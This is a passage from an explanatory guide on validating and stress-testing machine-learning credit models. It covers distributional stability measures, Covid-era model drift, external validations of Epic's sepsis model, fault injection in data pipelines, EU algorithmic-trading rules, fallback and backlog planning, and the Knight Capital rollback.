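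A simple version needs only the figures from the earlier example, in which the card model was right about 94% of easy clients and 50% of hard ones. If h is the share of hard clients, overall accuracy is 0.94 − 0.44h. If the bank needs at least 75% accuracy, h can rise to about 43%, compared with 30% in the test data. The bank can then check whether the share came close to 43% in the last recession. Even if staff tracked the share of hard clients directly, a rise from 30% to 43% would give a PSI below 0.1. The population would count as stable under the usual rule of thumb, although accuracy would have fallen to the bank's minimum.

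Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, turn this reverse question into a general measure. They allow two kinds of change to the test data. One alters the records themselves, as a measurement error would. The other keeps the records but gives some of them more weight, as if such people had become more common. Changing a record x into x′ and its weight from 1 to w costs:

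θ₁ × w × d(x, x′) + θ₂ × (w ln w − w + 1)

Here d is the squared distance between the two records, and θ₁ and θ₂ set how much each kind of change adds to the cost. The outcome stays fixed, and the weights must average 1. A model's stability is the lowest average cost at which its loss reaches a level the validator chose. A higher value is better because it takes a larger change to raise the loss to that level.

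Setting θ₁ to infinity means that only the weights can change, not the records. For a model that is wrong about 19% of clients, the smallest reweighting that raises the error rate to 30% gives every wrongly predicted client a weight of 1.58 and everyone else 0.86. The measure is then 0.035 times θ₂ and, like the worst-sample curve, depends only on the original error rate. When the records can also change, the measure distinguishes between equally accurate models, because clients close to the cut-off need only small changes to cross it, and a model with many such clients is less stable.

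Blanchet and colleagues trained neural networks to predict Californians' incomes in three ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with a method that emphasises the records the model predicts worst. Both alternatives made the network more stable than normal training. Adversarial training helped more when records were altered, while the other method helped more when records were reweighted to change the mix of people. They found the same pattern in data on public health insurance and on deaths of Covid-19 patients in Brazil. A bank that has trained its model to withstand false applications therefore shouldn't assume the model is also ready for a different mix of applicants.

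The measure can also test one input at a time. Among 6,882 Brazilian patents, both a linear model and a neural network were very sensitive to age. When Blanchet and colleagues split the linear model's results by age group, its accuracy was high for patients under 40 and those 70 or over, but its F1 score, averaged over deaths and survivals, was much lower in both groups. They suggest that the model predicted survival for the young and death for the old almost regardless of symptoms. Such a model would do badly if a new variant of the virus began to kill younger people. Training a separate model for each age group substantially raised the F1 score for the youngest and oldest patients.

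Stability has no natural unit and changes with θ₁ and θ₂, so it is hard to set a pass mark for it. It works best for comparing models under the same settings. The experiments also measure stability on data from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether the more stable models lose less accuracy in another state or a later year, which a bank would want to know.

Scenario tests are easier to explain to a board, but they cover only what someone thought of. A reverse test doesn't need an economic scenario, but the smallest damaging change it finds may be one that no economy would produce. It makes sense to run the reverse test first and then ask economists and lending staff what could cause a similar change. Neither method shows what would actually happen to the hypothetical clients. A validator can therefore tell that something is wrong if predicted risk falls in the downturn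 scenario, but if it rises from 22% to 30%, the test can't show whether 30% is right.

### The limits of reshuffled data

PiML's scenarios, like any method that only changes weights, use people whom the bank has already seen repay or default under the conditions of the time. A validator can select the Taiwanese clients who were three months late in 2005, but can't learn from them how such clients behave during a payment holiday or after a change in bankruptcy law. Selecting on outcomes can raise the number of reliable payers who default in the test sample, but it can't show whether more reliable payers will actually default, or which ones.

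Reweighting also can't add people who aren't in the data, such as borrowers with a new kind of loan that nobody in the sample has. Lenders also never find out whether the applicants they declined would have repaid. If a rival closes and its riskier customers apply to the bank, the bank's old data may contain very few people like them. The validator can alter records to supply the missing inputs, but still has to guess the outcomes.

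The bank can state that guess openly. In the invented example, it could assume that clients who pay on time default at 25% instead of 15%, and calculate how much more money it would need to set aside. This scenario isn't evidence about the future, but it covers a risk that reshuffling misses. Records from an earlier recession would be better, if the bank has kept them.

### What happened during Covid-19

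In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 17 British banks and nine foreign ones operating in Britain, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of the banks, or roughly nine, reported that Covid-19 had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021).

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, describe the survey more fully and attribute the harm to both data drift and concept drift. Unemployment rose, and lenders let many mortgage borrowers postpone payments. Banks had to recalibrate their models, including traditional ones. No sample of borrowers from 2019 would have included people who had stopped paying with the lender's agreement, so a bank could have run every test in PiML beforehand without finding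 the problem.

The survey can't show how serious the harm was. Banks could report only a small or a large effect, and the published results don't show how much accuracy the affected models lost or whether those models were important. In August 2020, government support and postponed payments were probably still delaying defaults, so some banks that reported no harm may not have been able to see it yet. The results also don't compare banks that had tested their models for resilience with banks that hadn't, so they don't show whether testing helped. The Bank of England concluded that firms need more continuous monitoring and validation, which is reasonable because tests on old data could not have covered the payment holidays.

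The software company Epic sells a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

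The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. A PSI calculated across the 24 hospitals from the shares of patients with and without an alert would have been only about 0.1, at the rule-of-thumb limit for stability. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so some or all of the extra alerts may have been correct. But they point out that even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

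### The Epic sepsis model outside its original hospitals

Epic's own tests at three sites found an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. The model missed sepsis in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays where it occurred (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

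The researchers tested the model on a new population, but they also changed what counted as a correct prediction. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Some of the fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 therefore comes from the definition and timing of sepsis, but nobody has published a breakdown showing how much. Testing on a reshuffled population would not have exposed the flawed label, because every record would still have carried it.

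There is clearer evidence that patient mix also matters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

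Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses boosted trees trained on each health system's own patients, and a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and did better at every site. This comparison is more trustworthy than comparing 0.82 with the 0.63 from 2021, because both versions were tested on the same patients using the same definition of sepsis.

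The new version's performance still varies greatly between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan has to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia can use a threshold of 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more of its cases. At the thresholds that catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

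The evaluation method also affects the result. When Wong and colleagues judged each hospital visit once, Michigan's AUC was 0.82. When they judged every 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed at any point in the stay, the AUC for the same model and patients was 0.72. Validators who compare two sites or periods therefore need to first choose one outcome definition and evaluation method for both, or they may attribute a difference in method to the population.

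Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the new version on its own patients before relying on it. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

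## Testing against broken data and failing systems

A model can also fail when its clients haven't changed, because the bank's own systems deliver wrong or late data about them. The model gets its inputs from a pipeline, a chain of programs that collects records, combines them and calculates each variable. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions, three of them at banks, with a total of 37 people who build or run machine-learning systems. Faulty data was the dominant kind of internal failure and came up in six of the seven discussions.

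These faults rarely stop a model. It calculates a score from whatever numbers arrive, so a broken pipeline tends to cause wrong decisions instead of an error message. The table applies some common faults to the card model. (A join matches rows in two tables by something they share, such as a client number.)

| Fault | Example | What the model receives | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | The supplier leaves out some clients' latest payment status | Whatever the pipeline fills in, such as 0 | Only if staff count the gaps before the pipeline fills them |
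| Failed join | Client numbers in one table gain a prefix and no longer match | Zeros in every payment variable at once | Probably if it affects everyone, perhaps not if it affects some |
| Stale feed | The monthly update fails | Last month's values | Rarely, unless someone checks the date of the data |
| Changed units | Bills arrive in thousands of NT$ | Values 1,000 times too small | Usually, if anyone checks the range |
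| Changed codes | A status of 2 now means two missed payments in total, not two months late | A permitted value with a new meaning | Rarely, because a range check passes |
| Timeout | Payment records miss the time limit | Nothing, or default values | Yes if the request fails, often not if the software fills in defaults |
| Overload | Applications arrive faster than the servers can score them | Late or incomplete requests | Usually, because customers are waiting |

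Stale data is hard to spot because every value was once correct. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes a pipeline that had not run successfully for weeks before a drop in accuracy exposed it. A lender would probably wait longer to see such a drop. One team in the group discussions needed a few months to notice that a filter had removed a quarter of its data. Another found an empty input only because the model was handling far fewer requests than usual.

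Alerts help only if people read them. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers at Meta got an alert when the share of filled-in values for a variable fell by more than 30%, but silenced these alerts because so many were false. A financial technology team in the group discussions had cut its false alerts by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as when blanks rose and the predictions changed.

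Data from an outside supplier can also be wrong even when no value is missing or out of range. In 2022, the credit bureau Equifax sold lenders wrong credit scores after it put "test code" on a live scoring server, according to *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* by the CFPB, the American consumer-finance regulator. American Banker's *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors* reports that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 had scores at least 25 points too low. A range check would miss a score of 690 that should have been 715. A lender would be more likely to catch the error by comparing each client's new score with last month's and asking the bureau about unexplained drops.

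### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, validators cause a fault deliberately, away from the live system, and record what happens:

1. List everything the model depends on, including tables, joins, suppliers, update schedules and time limits.
2. Choose realistic faults for each dependency.
3. Apply one fault at a time to older data with known outcomes, and let the pipeline fill any gaps as it would in live use.
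4. Compare the model's accuracy and decisions with and without the fault.
5. Cause the same fault in a test copy of the whole system, and record whether the system raised an alarm, refused to decide or carried on silently.

Listing the dependencies can take the most time. In five of the seven group discussions, teams had no systematic map of how data reached their model, and one team spent two weeks tracing a fault to a changed setting. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) explains that tracing faults is slow because the symptom usually appears several steps after the cause.

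*Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework* (2023) describes a framework that uses existing knowledge of the data to choose faults and applies them one at a time, so a validator can tell which fault caused the damage. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) presents a similar tool for systems that search documents before answering. Developers pick a stage and a fault, and the tool reports how often the software identifies the right stage.

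Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, set out how to reproduce six kinds of fault.

| Fault | What the pipeline has to record | How to reproduce it on older data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Which values were blank before filling | Blank the same extra share and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does |
| Failed join | Whether each match succeeded | Remove every field from the joined table for the same share of clients |
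| Stale snapshot | The age of the stored values | Swap in older stored values of the same age |
| Delayed events | How far processing has fallen behind | Drop the latest events and recalculate |
| Changed codes or units | The source value beside the converted one | Apply the new conversion to the old source values |
| Partial software update | Which version handled each record | Recalculate with the same mix of versions |

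With the Taiwanese data, a validator can simulate a feed that is one month out of date by putting August's figures in September's columns, July's in August's, and so on. The data starts in April, so the validator has to repeat a value in that month's columns.

### A failed join in the card model

The simplified card model from earlier correctly predicts a 70% risk for clients who are two months late and 15% for everyone else. Of 6,000 test clients, 600 are late. Suppose the bank cuts the credit limit of any client whose predicted risk is above 21%. The validator makes the payments join fail for a random half of the clients. The pipeline fills the missing values with 0, which the model treats as "not late".

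| | Data intact | Join fails for half |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who appear late | 600 | 300 |
| Late clients who wrongly keep their full limit | 0 | 300 |
| Number of those who default | 0 | 210 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Correct yes-or-no predictions | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| Average predicted risk | 20.5% | 17.8% |
| PSI of payment status | – | 0.04 |

The bank makes 300 wrong decisions, yet accuracy falls by only two percentage points and the PSI stays well within the stable range. AUC drops more noticeably, but in live use the bank could calculate it only after learning the outcomes. Counting failed matches would reveal the problem the same day.

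A safer system would refuse to score anyone without a match, but 3,000 clients would then wait for a manual decision, including 2,700 whom the model would have treated correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many cases staff can handle and how much the 210 defaults would cost. One practitioner interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) wrote checks that intentionally "break the pipeline" when data quality falls below a threshold.

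Tests that simulate random failures can understate the harm a fault would do. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) points out that real gaps usually follow a pattern, and that loan data may lack repayment histories for exactly the people most likely to default. Most benchmarks still remove values at random. If the card model's join failed for a random 10% of clients, it would hide about 60 late payers. If it failed for a 10% that included every late payer, because the collections department keeps their records in a separate table, it would hide all 600. Validators should therefore repeat the test with the fault concentrated in the riskiest group.

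### Retraining or repair

After the failed join, only 5% of clients appear to be late, down from 10%. The bank would see the same figures if half the late clients had really caught up with their payments. In both cases the model predicts that 17.8% of clients will default. If the clients had caught up, that prediction would be correct and the model would need no change. With the failed join, 20.5% still default, and the join needs to be fixed.

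Retraining would be a mistake here. Of the 5,700 clients who appear to be on time, 1,020 default, so a model retrained on the broken data would learn a risk of 17.9% for on-time clients. Once engineers repaired the join, the default rate among clients recorded as on time would return to 15%, and the new model would overstate their risk by about a fifth. The usual check on held-out data wouldn't catch this, because those records contain the same fault and would show the same 17.9%. Shankar and colleagues describe this cycle at Meta, where models often retrain before engineers have fixed the bug.

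Retraining is appropriate for concept drift, or when a type of client that was rare in the training data has become common, but only if the change lasts. One team in the group discussions retrained its model on data from a temporary event, and performance fell when the event ended.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Two standard methods estimate a model's current accuracy before anyone knows the outcomes. Importance weighting reweights older records so that their mix of inputs matches the new data, then measures the model's accuracy on them. It assumes that clients with the same recorded inputs carry the same risk as before. Optimal transport pairs new records with older ones and assigns the older outcomes to the new records. It assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes haven't.

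In the card example, importance weighting would give the old late clients half weight and estimate a default rate of 17.8%, which is right if clients caught up with their payments. Optimal transport would keep the old rate of 20.5%, which is right only if the join failed.

Leest and colleagues measured how much this matters with a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will leave. They increased the share of inactive users to imitate a change in behaviour, and set activity to zero in a random half of the rows to imitate a failed join. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed leavers and false alarms. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 trials.

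| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.41 makes an estimate useless. When both changes occurred, the two methods did worse than assuming no change, probably because the changes pushed F1 in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. The 0.01 is also close to a best case, because adding inactive users doesn't change how each kind of user behaves, and importance weighting relies on that assumption. Under concept drift, importance weighting would miss part of the effect.

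Their own method handles the two causes separately. The validator applies the known faults to older data with known outcomes, then reweights that data using only variables the faults didn't touch. If each record shows whether its join succeeded, the validator can also estimate the new mix of clients from the intact records alone. In the card example, 10% of the clients whose join succeeded are still late, so the population hasn't changed and the apparent improvement comes from the fault. This estimate works only if join failures are unrelated to who the client is.

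Leest and colleagues tested the method by adding known faults to 15 public datasets. In one, a set of Lending Club loans, they blanked a single variable for half or all borrowers, or a group of variables for a quarter or half of them. Assuming the AUC hadn't changed gave an average error of 0.028, the same as optimal transport. Importance weighting gave 0.021 and the combined method 0.012. But the combined method did worse than assuming no change on the loans' F1 score, with an error of 0.034 compared with 0.029.

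### Deciding what to repair first

A validator can also estimate how much a repair would help by running the test with every fault, then again with one removed. On the loans, missing data changed the AUC by about 0.012 on average, while altered codes and scales changed it by about 0.013. The combined method's estimates of these effects were off by 0.004 and 0.003. The same faults changed accuracy by 2.6 and 5.5 percentage points, perhaps because they shifted many borrowers' scores without changing their order much.

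A large fault doesn't always do much damage. Leest and colleagues followed the streaming model for 12 weeks with five faults that came and went, while outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the join to the customer profiles failed for a substantial share of users, but fixing it would have improved the model only slightly, and less than correcting a changed list of payment types. In week 9, correcting a change in currency units would have helped most, but a test that ignored the change in population estimated that this repair would make the model slightly worse. By week 12, replacing the stale activity data would have lowered F1, because the model would have missed more leavers, even though it would have raised fewer false alarms.

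The method failed in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled and its estimates did not show a sharp fall in performance. Performance also fell that week without the added faults. A bank that relied on such estimates in a downturn could miss a similar change, so it still has to check real outcomes when they arrive.

Leest and colleagues simulated the faults in these experiments and usually assumed that staff had identified every one correctly. When they left some faults out of the test, the estimates became less accurate. Their pipelines were also simpler than many real ones, and they had no suitable data for testing stale feeds on loans. The results support keeping the records the method needs, such as join flags and the age of each snapshot, which are also useful for repairs. It is less certain that a bank could trust the estimates enough to leave a fault unrepaired.

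### Trading firms and the law

Validators cannot reproduce timeouts and overload by altering old data, so they have to test the system itself by delaying responses from its suppliers or flooding it with requests. The European Union requires a version of this from investment firms that trade by algorithm. A faulty trading program can send many unwanted orders before anyone reacts, as one did at the American firm Knight Capital in 2012.

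*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms to test trading algorithms for unintended behaviour and under stressed market conditions, in an environment separate from live trading. Firms may use a test environment from an exchange or a vendor, but they are still responsible for the results. Before launch, they must also cap the size of an algorithm's positions and the number of instruments it trades, orders it sends and trading venues it uses.

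Every year, the firm validates its algorithms, its approval process and its plans for disruption. Risk-management staff write the validation report, internal auditors (if the firm has any) audit it, and senior managers approve it. The firm then has to fix any deficiencies the report identifies. For American banks, by contrast, the fixed annual model review ended in 2026.

As part of this exercise, firms run their systems at twice the highest number of messages they sent and received in the previous six months, and separately at twice their highest trading volume. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restated both requirements in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), though it accepted "a reasonable level of assurance" for trading volume because a full trade is harder to simulate. Britain's version of these rules is in *Chapter II Resilience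 of Trading Systems* (2017), which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) last updated in October 2025.

The fixed multiple is easy to check, but a quiet half-year lowers the required test load. If a firm's busiest day in that period had a million messages, its system can pass at two million and still fail when a market crash brings five million. The Commission also didn't specify whether to count messages by the day or by the second. If a firm spreads the doubled total evenly over a day, its test could miss an overload caused by a few seconds of heavy traffic.

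RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader sent each order. Other controls switch an algorithm off after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated person turns it on again. Others raise alerts within five seconds of a suspicious event. The annual stress test also covers these controls, which is sensible because a firm is most likely to need them when its systems are overloaded.

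The required volume tests show whether a system can cope with the load, but not whether it would trade sensibly on wrong prices. Firms must check that they process an exchange's data correctly and must consider lost or altered data in their continuity plans. RTS 6 doesn't require them to feed an algorithm stale or mis-scaled prices and measure the loss, but they could do this with fault injection.

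ESMA's briefing recommends that firms consider retesting after they replace a data feed or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested major change. This advice isn't binding. RTS 6 doesn't explicitly mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*.

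Legal duties haven't made practice uniform. After a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed the controls that block faulty orders before they reach an exchange. They found that most firms had such controls, but set them up and governed them in ways that were "often divergent and not always robust". The review didn't measure whether firms that test more have fewer incidents.

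A card lender could use the same volume test. If its busiest hour in the past six months brought 4,000 applications, it could send 8,000 in an hour to a test copy of the system while delaying the payment records, then count how many decisions used default values. The kill function is harder to copy because a lender that switches off its model still has applicants waiting, so it needs a fallback. A trading firm that cancels its orders can stay out of the market while it investigates, although it still has to manage the positions it holds.

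## Planning for recovery when a model fails

When a lender withdraws its credit card model during the working day, people who applied that morning still expect an answer. How soon they get one depends mostly on what staff prepared before the failure. The table covers the period from the first alarm to the return of normal service. Job titles differ between firms, but someone must be responsible for each decision.

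| Step | Who decides | What must exist beforehand | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Monitoring staff, or an automatic rule | Agreed thresholds, and someone on duty to read the alerts | Staff have learned to ignore the alerts |
| Decision to intervene | The model's owner, or risk-control staff if the owner hesitates | Written authority to switch the model off, with named deputies | Everyone waits until they are sure of the cause |
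| Containment | Operations staff | An off switch, and a list of the systems that use the model's output | Another system keeps using stored scores |
| Fallback | The model's owner, from a list that validators have approved | A tested substitute with enough staff to run it | The substitute relies on the same broken data |
| Diagnosis | Engineers and developers | Stored inputs, outputs and version numbers | Engineers experiment on the live system |
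| Repair | Developers, or an outside supplier | Earlier code and clean training data | Developers retrain the model on faulty data |
| Revalidation | Validators | Tests and pass marks chosen before the failure | The lender assumes the old approval still applies |
| Return to service | The model's owner, with the validators' consent | A plan for a gradual restart and for the backlog | Temporary fixes stay in place |

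### Noticing the failure and deciding to act

A trigger is a threshold that requires someone to respond when a measurement crosses it. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend setting limits on how far the most important inputs may drift and reviewing the model when an input exceeds its limit. They also recommend revalidating a model after certain events, such as a change in interest rates or a new regulation, even if the monitoring figures look normal.

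Reviewing a model is much less disruptive than switching it off, so each response needs its own threshold. A bank might open a review when the population stability index of payment status passes 0.1, but withdraw the model only when payment records fail to match for more than 5% of clients. If both thresholds were sensitive, staff would soon lose patience with the false alarms. If the bank runs 20 independent input checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm will occur on about 18% of days, or once every five or six days.

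Statistical limits also miss some faults completely. In *How to spot outliers*, Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026) inserted eight kinds of artificial error into daily valuations of 183 credit-derivative trades at the investment bank UBS. None of their six statistical detectors caught a frozen value, because yesterday's figure still looks normal today. A fixed rule that checks for unchanged values caught every one, which is unsurprising because the researchers created these errors by repeating old values. Some prices do stay the same overnight, so a bank that copied the rule would have to measure how many false alarms it raises.

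After an alarm, the model's owner usually has to decide whether to keep using the model before anyone knows the cause. Suppose a lender's model decides 9,000 applications a day, and the suspected fault, if real, makes 5% of those decisions wrong, or 450 a day. The lender could switch to a scorecard, a simple model that adds up points for facts such as income and late payments. The scorecard makes about 70 more mistakes a day than the healthy model would. If only mistakes matter, the lender should switch once the chance of a real fault exceeds 70/450, or about 16%. Delays to customers raise that threshold, but it may still be far below certainty.

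The model's owner has a reason to delay switching it off, because the lending division loses business while the model is off. Risk-control staff should therefore also have the power to switch it off, including at weekends.

### Containing the damage

Containment stops the harm from spreading while staff look for the cause, and it doesn't always require switching the model off. If the payments join fails only for clients of one branch, the lender can send those clients to manual review and leave the rest to the model. The lender can also cap the credit limits the model may grant.

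Staff should hold any model decisions that the lender has not yet sent, pause automatic retraining, and save the inputs and outputs as evidence. They also need to warn everyone else who uses the scores, because switching the model off in the lending system does not remove scores that a capital calculation has already copied into its own database.

### Choosing a fallback

The best substitute depends on what has failed.

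| Fallback | Works best when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version of the model | An update caused the fault | The inputs are wrong, or clients' behaviour has changed |
| Simpler model | The main model's software fails, or some inputs are missing | It needs the missing inputs, or nobody has tested it recently |
| Fixed rules | The lender needs something quick to run and easy to explain | Many cases are borderline, or applicants learn the rules |
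| Manual work | Cases are few, unusual or valuable | Applications outnumber the staff, or reviewers are out of practice |
| Overlay | Staff know the size and direction of the error | The error differs between clients or keeps changing |
| Stopping the service | Wrong decisions would do more harm than delay | People depend on the service and have no alternative |

The University of Michigan could switch off its sepsis alerts in 2020 because clinicians could still diagnose sepsis themselves. But if a bank stopped approving card payments, its customers would be left unable to pay at the till.

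An overlay that corrects the average prediction can still be wrong for individual clients. In the earlier invented example of changed behaviour, the model predicted a default rate of 20.5% and the actual rate was 29.5%. Multiplying every prediction by 1.44 corrects the average. But clients who pay on time now default at 25%, and the overlay predicts 21.6%. It also raises the prediction for late clients from 70% to 101%, which is impossible. The overlay would help the bank decide how much money to set aside for the whole portfolio, but the bank shouldn't use it to judge individual clients.

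Validators need to test a fallback as they would the main model, and under the conditions in which it would be used. Suppose a lender's fallback is a rule that declines anyone with two missed payments. If the join that adds payment records has failed and the pipeline fills the gaps with zeros, no client appears to have missed a payment and the rule declines nobody. The lender needs either a second source of payment data or an instruction to refer clients without a matching payment record to a human reviewer.

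Validators also have to measure the fallback's accuracy on recent applicants, choose a cut-off for it and run it at full volume. A scorecard built in 2019 may have been sound then, but its points reflect the borrowers of that time.

Manual fallbacks need the same scrutiny. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human reviewers count as a fallback only if the firm employs enough of them and they practise making decisions without the model. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm relies on its contact centre to take over if an AI customer-service assistant fails. Because the assistant works well, the firm is tempted to shrink the contact centre, and the fallback may disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. In another, a firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and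 then scraps the rules, so it cannot return to them if the model fails.

### How quickly a backlog grows

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a day. Its model decides 9,000 and sends the other 1,000 to staff, who can review 1,500 a day. If the model is out of service for two days, the 500 spare reviews a day are far too few to cover the 9,000 decisions it normally makes daily.

| | Staff only | Staff and scorecard |
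|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Decided by the scorecard | 0 | 14,000 |
| Decided by staff | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Left waiting | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| Days to clear at 500 a day | 34 | 6 |

The general formula is:

days to clear = days without the model × (A − F − M) / (M − R)

Here A is the number of applications a day, F the number the fallback can decide, M the number staff can review, and R the number they normally review. Without a scorecard, the backlog from each day of failure takes 17 days to clear. A scorecard that decides 7,000 applications a day cuts this to three days, and one that could decide 8,500 would leave no backlog.

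Extra reviewers slow the growth of the backlog and then help clear it faster. If the lender could double its manual capacity to 3,000 reviews a day, two days without the model or the scorecard would leave 14,000 applications waiting. Staff would then have spare capacity for 2,000 reviews a day and could clear the backlog in a week. That is nearly as good as using the scorecard, but the lender would have to find and train people to handle another 1,500 reviews a day.

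The 34-day estimate also depends on people deciding every waiting application. If the lender has saved complete inputs and trusts the repaired model, the model can decide most of them in minutes. If staff spend the two days on the 2,000 applications that always need a person, the remaining 17,000 will all be of a kind the model can decide. Saving the inputs costs very little compared with hiring reviewers, but it won't help if the supplier never delivered the payment records.

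An undetected fault creates a different backlog of decisions the lender has already sent. If the model was wrong for five days before anyone noticed, it decided 45,000 applications. At 500 a day, staff would need 90 days to review them all. A better method is to run the repaired model on the correct inputs and review only the cases where its decision differs. If that is 3% of them, staff have 1,350 cases and can finish in under three days. Some harm will remain, because people the lender wrongly refused may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

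### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring the previous version, known as a rollback, looks like the safest fallback because validators have already approved that version. The lender has to restore the model file along with the code that calculates the inputs, the data definitions, the software that runs the model, and that version's cut-offs and overlays, because predictions depend on all of them.

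Suppose a lender's data supplier changes its payment codes in June, so that 2 means two missed payments in total instead of two months late. The lender's developers retrain the model on the new codes, but the new version fails in July and the lender restores the one from May. The May version treats every 2 as a client who is two months late, so it overstates the risk of people who missed one payment last winter and another in spring. To use it, the lender has to translate the new codes back into the old ones, which it can do only if the supplier still sends enough detail.

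Cut-offs cause a similar problem. If the May version tended to overstate risk, the lender may have declined applicants with a predicted risk above 26% in May, then lowered the limit to 21% for the next version. If the lender restored the May version but kept the 21% limit, it would wrongly decline everyone scored between 21% and 26%.

Engineers can check a rollback by running saved applications from May through the restored version and comparing the results with the scores recorded at the time. Matching scores confirm that the engineers restored the right version, but not that it suits July's applicants, so validators also need to test it on recent data.

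The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) documents a rollback that made a failure much worse. The failure involved a trading firm's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router did not use machine learning, but the same mistake could happen with any software whose inputs and code have to match.

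In July 2012 Knight's staff installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held the code for an abandoned function called Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a marker within an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg relied on to detect when an order was complete, so the function kept sending orders.

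Staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so these servers began to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and it eventually lost over $460 million. The SEC found that the rollback worsened the problem but didn't estimate how much of the loss it caused. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

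Other steps had failed before the rollback. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw on a monitoring screen that a large position was building up. The screen didn't display Knight's limits and had no link to the router, so trading didn't stop automatically when the firm exceeded those limits. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If they had disconnected this one first, they could have looked for the cause without adding to the loss.

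### Repair, revalidation and return

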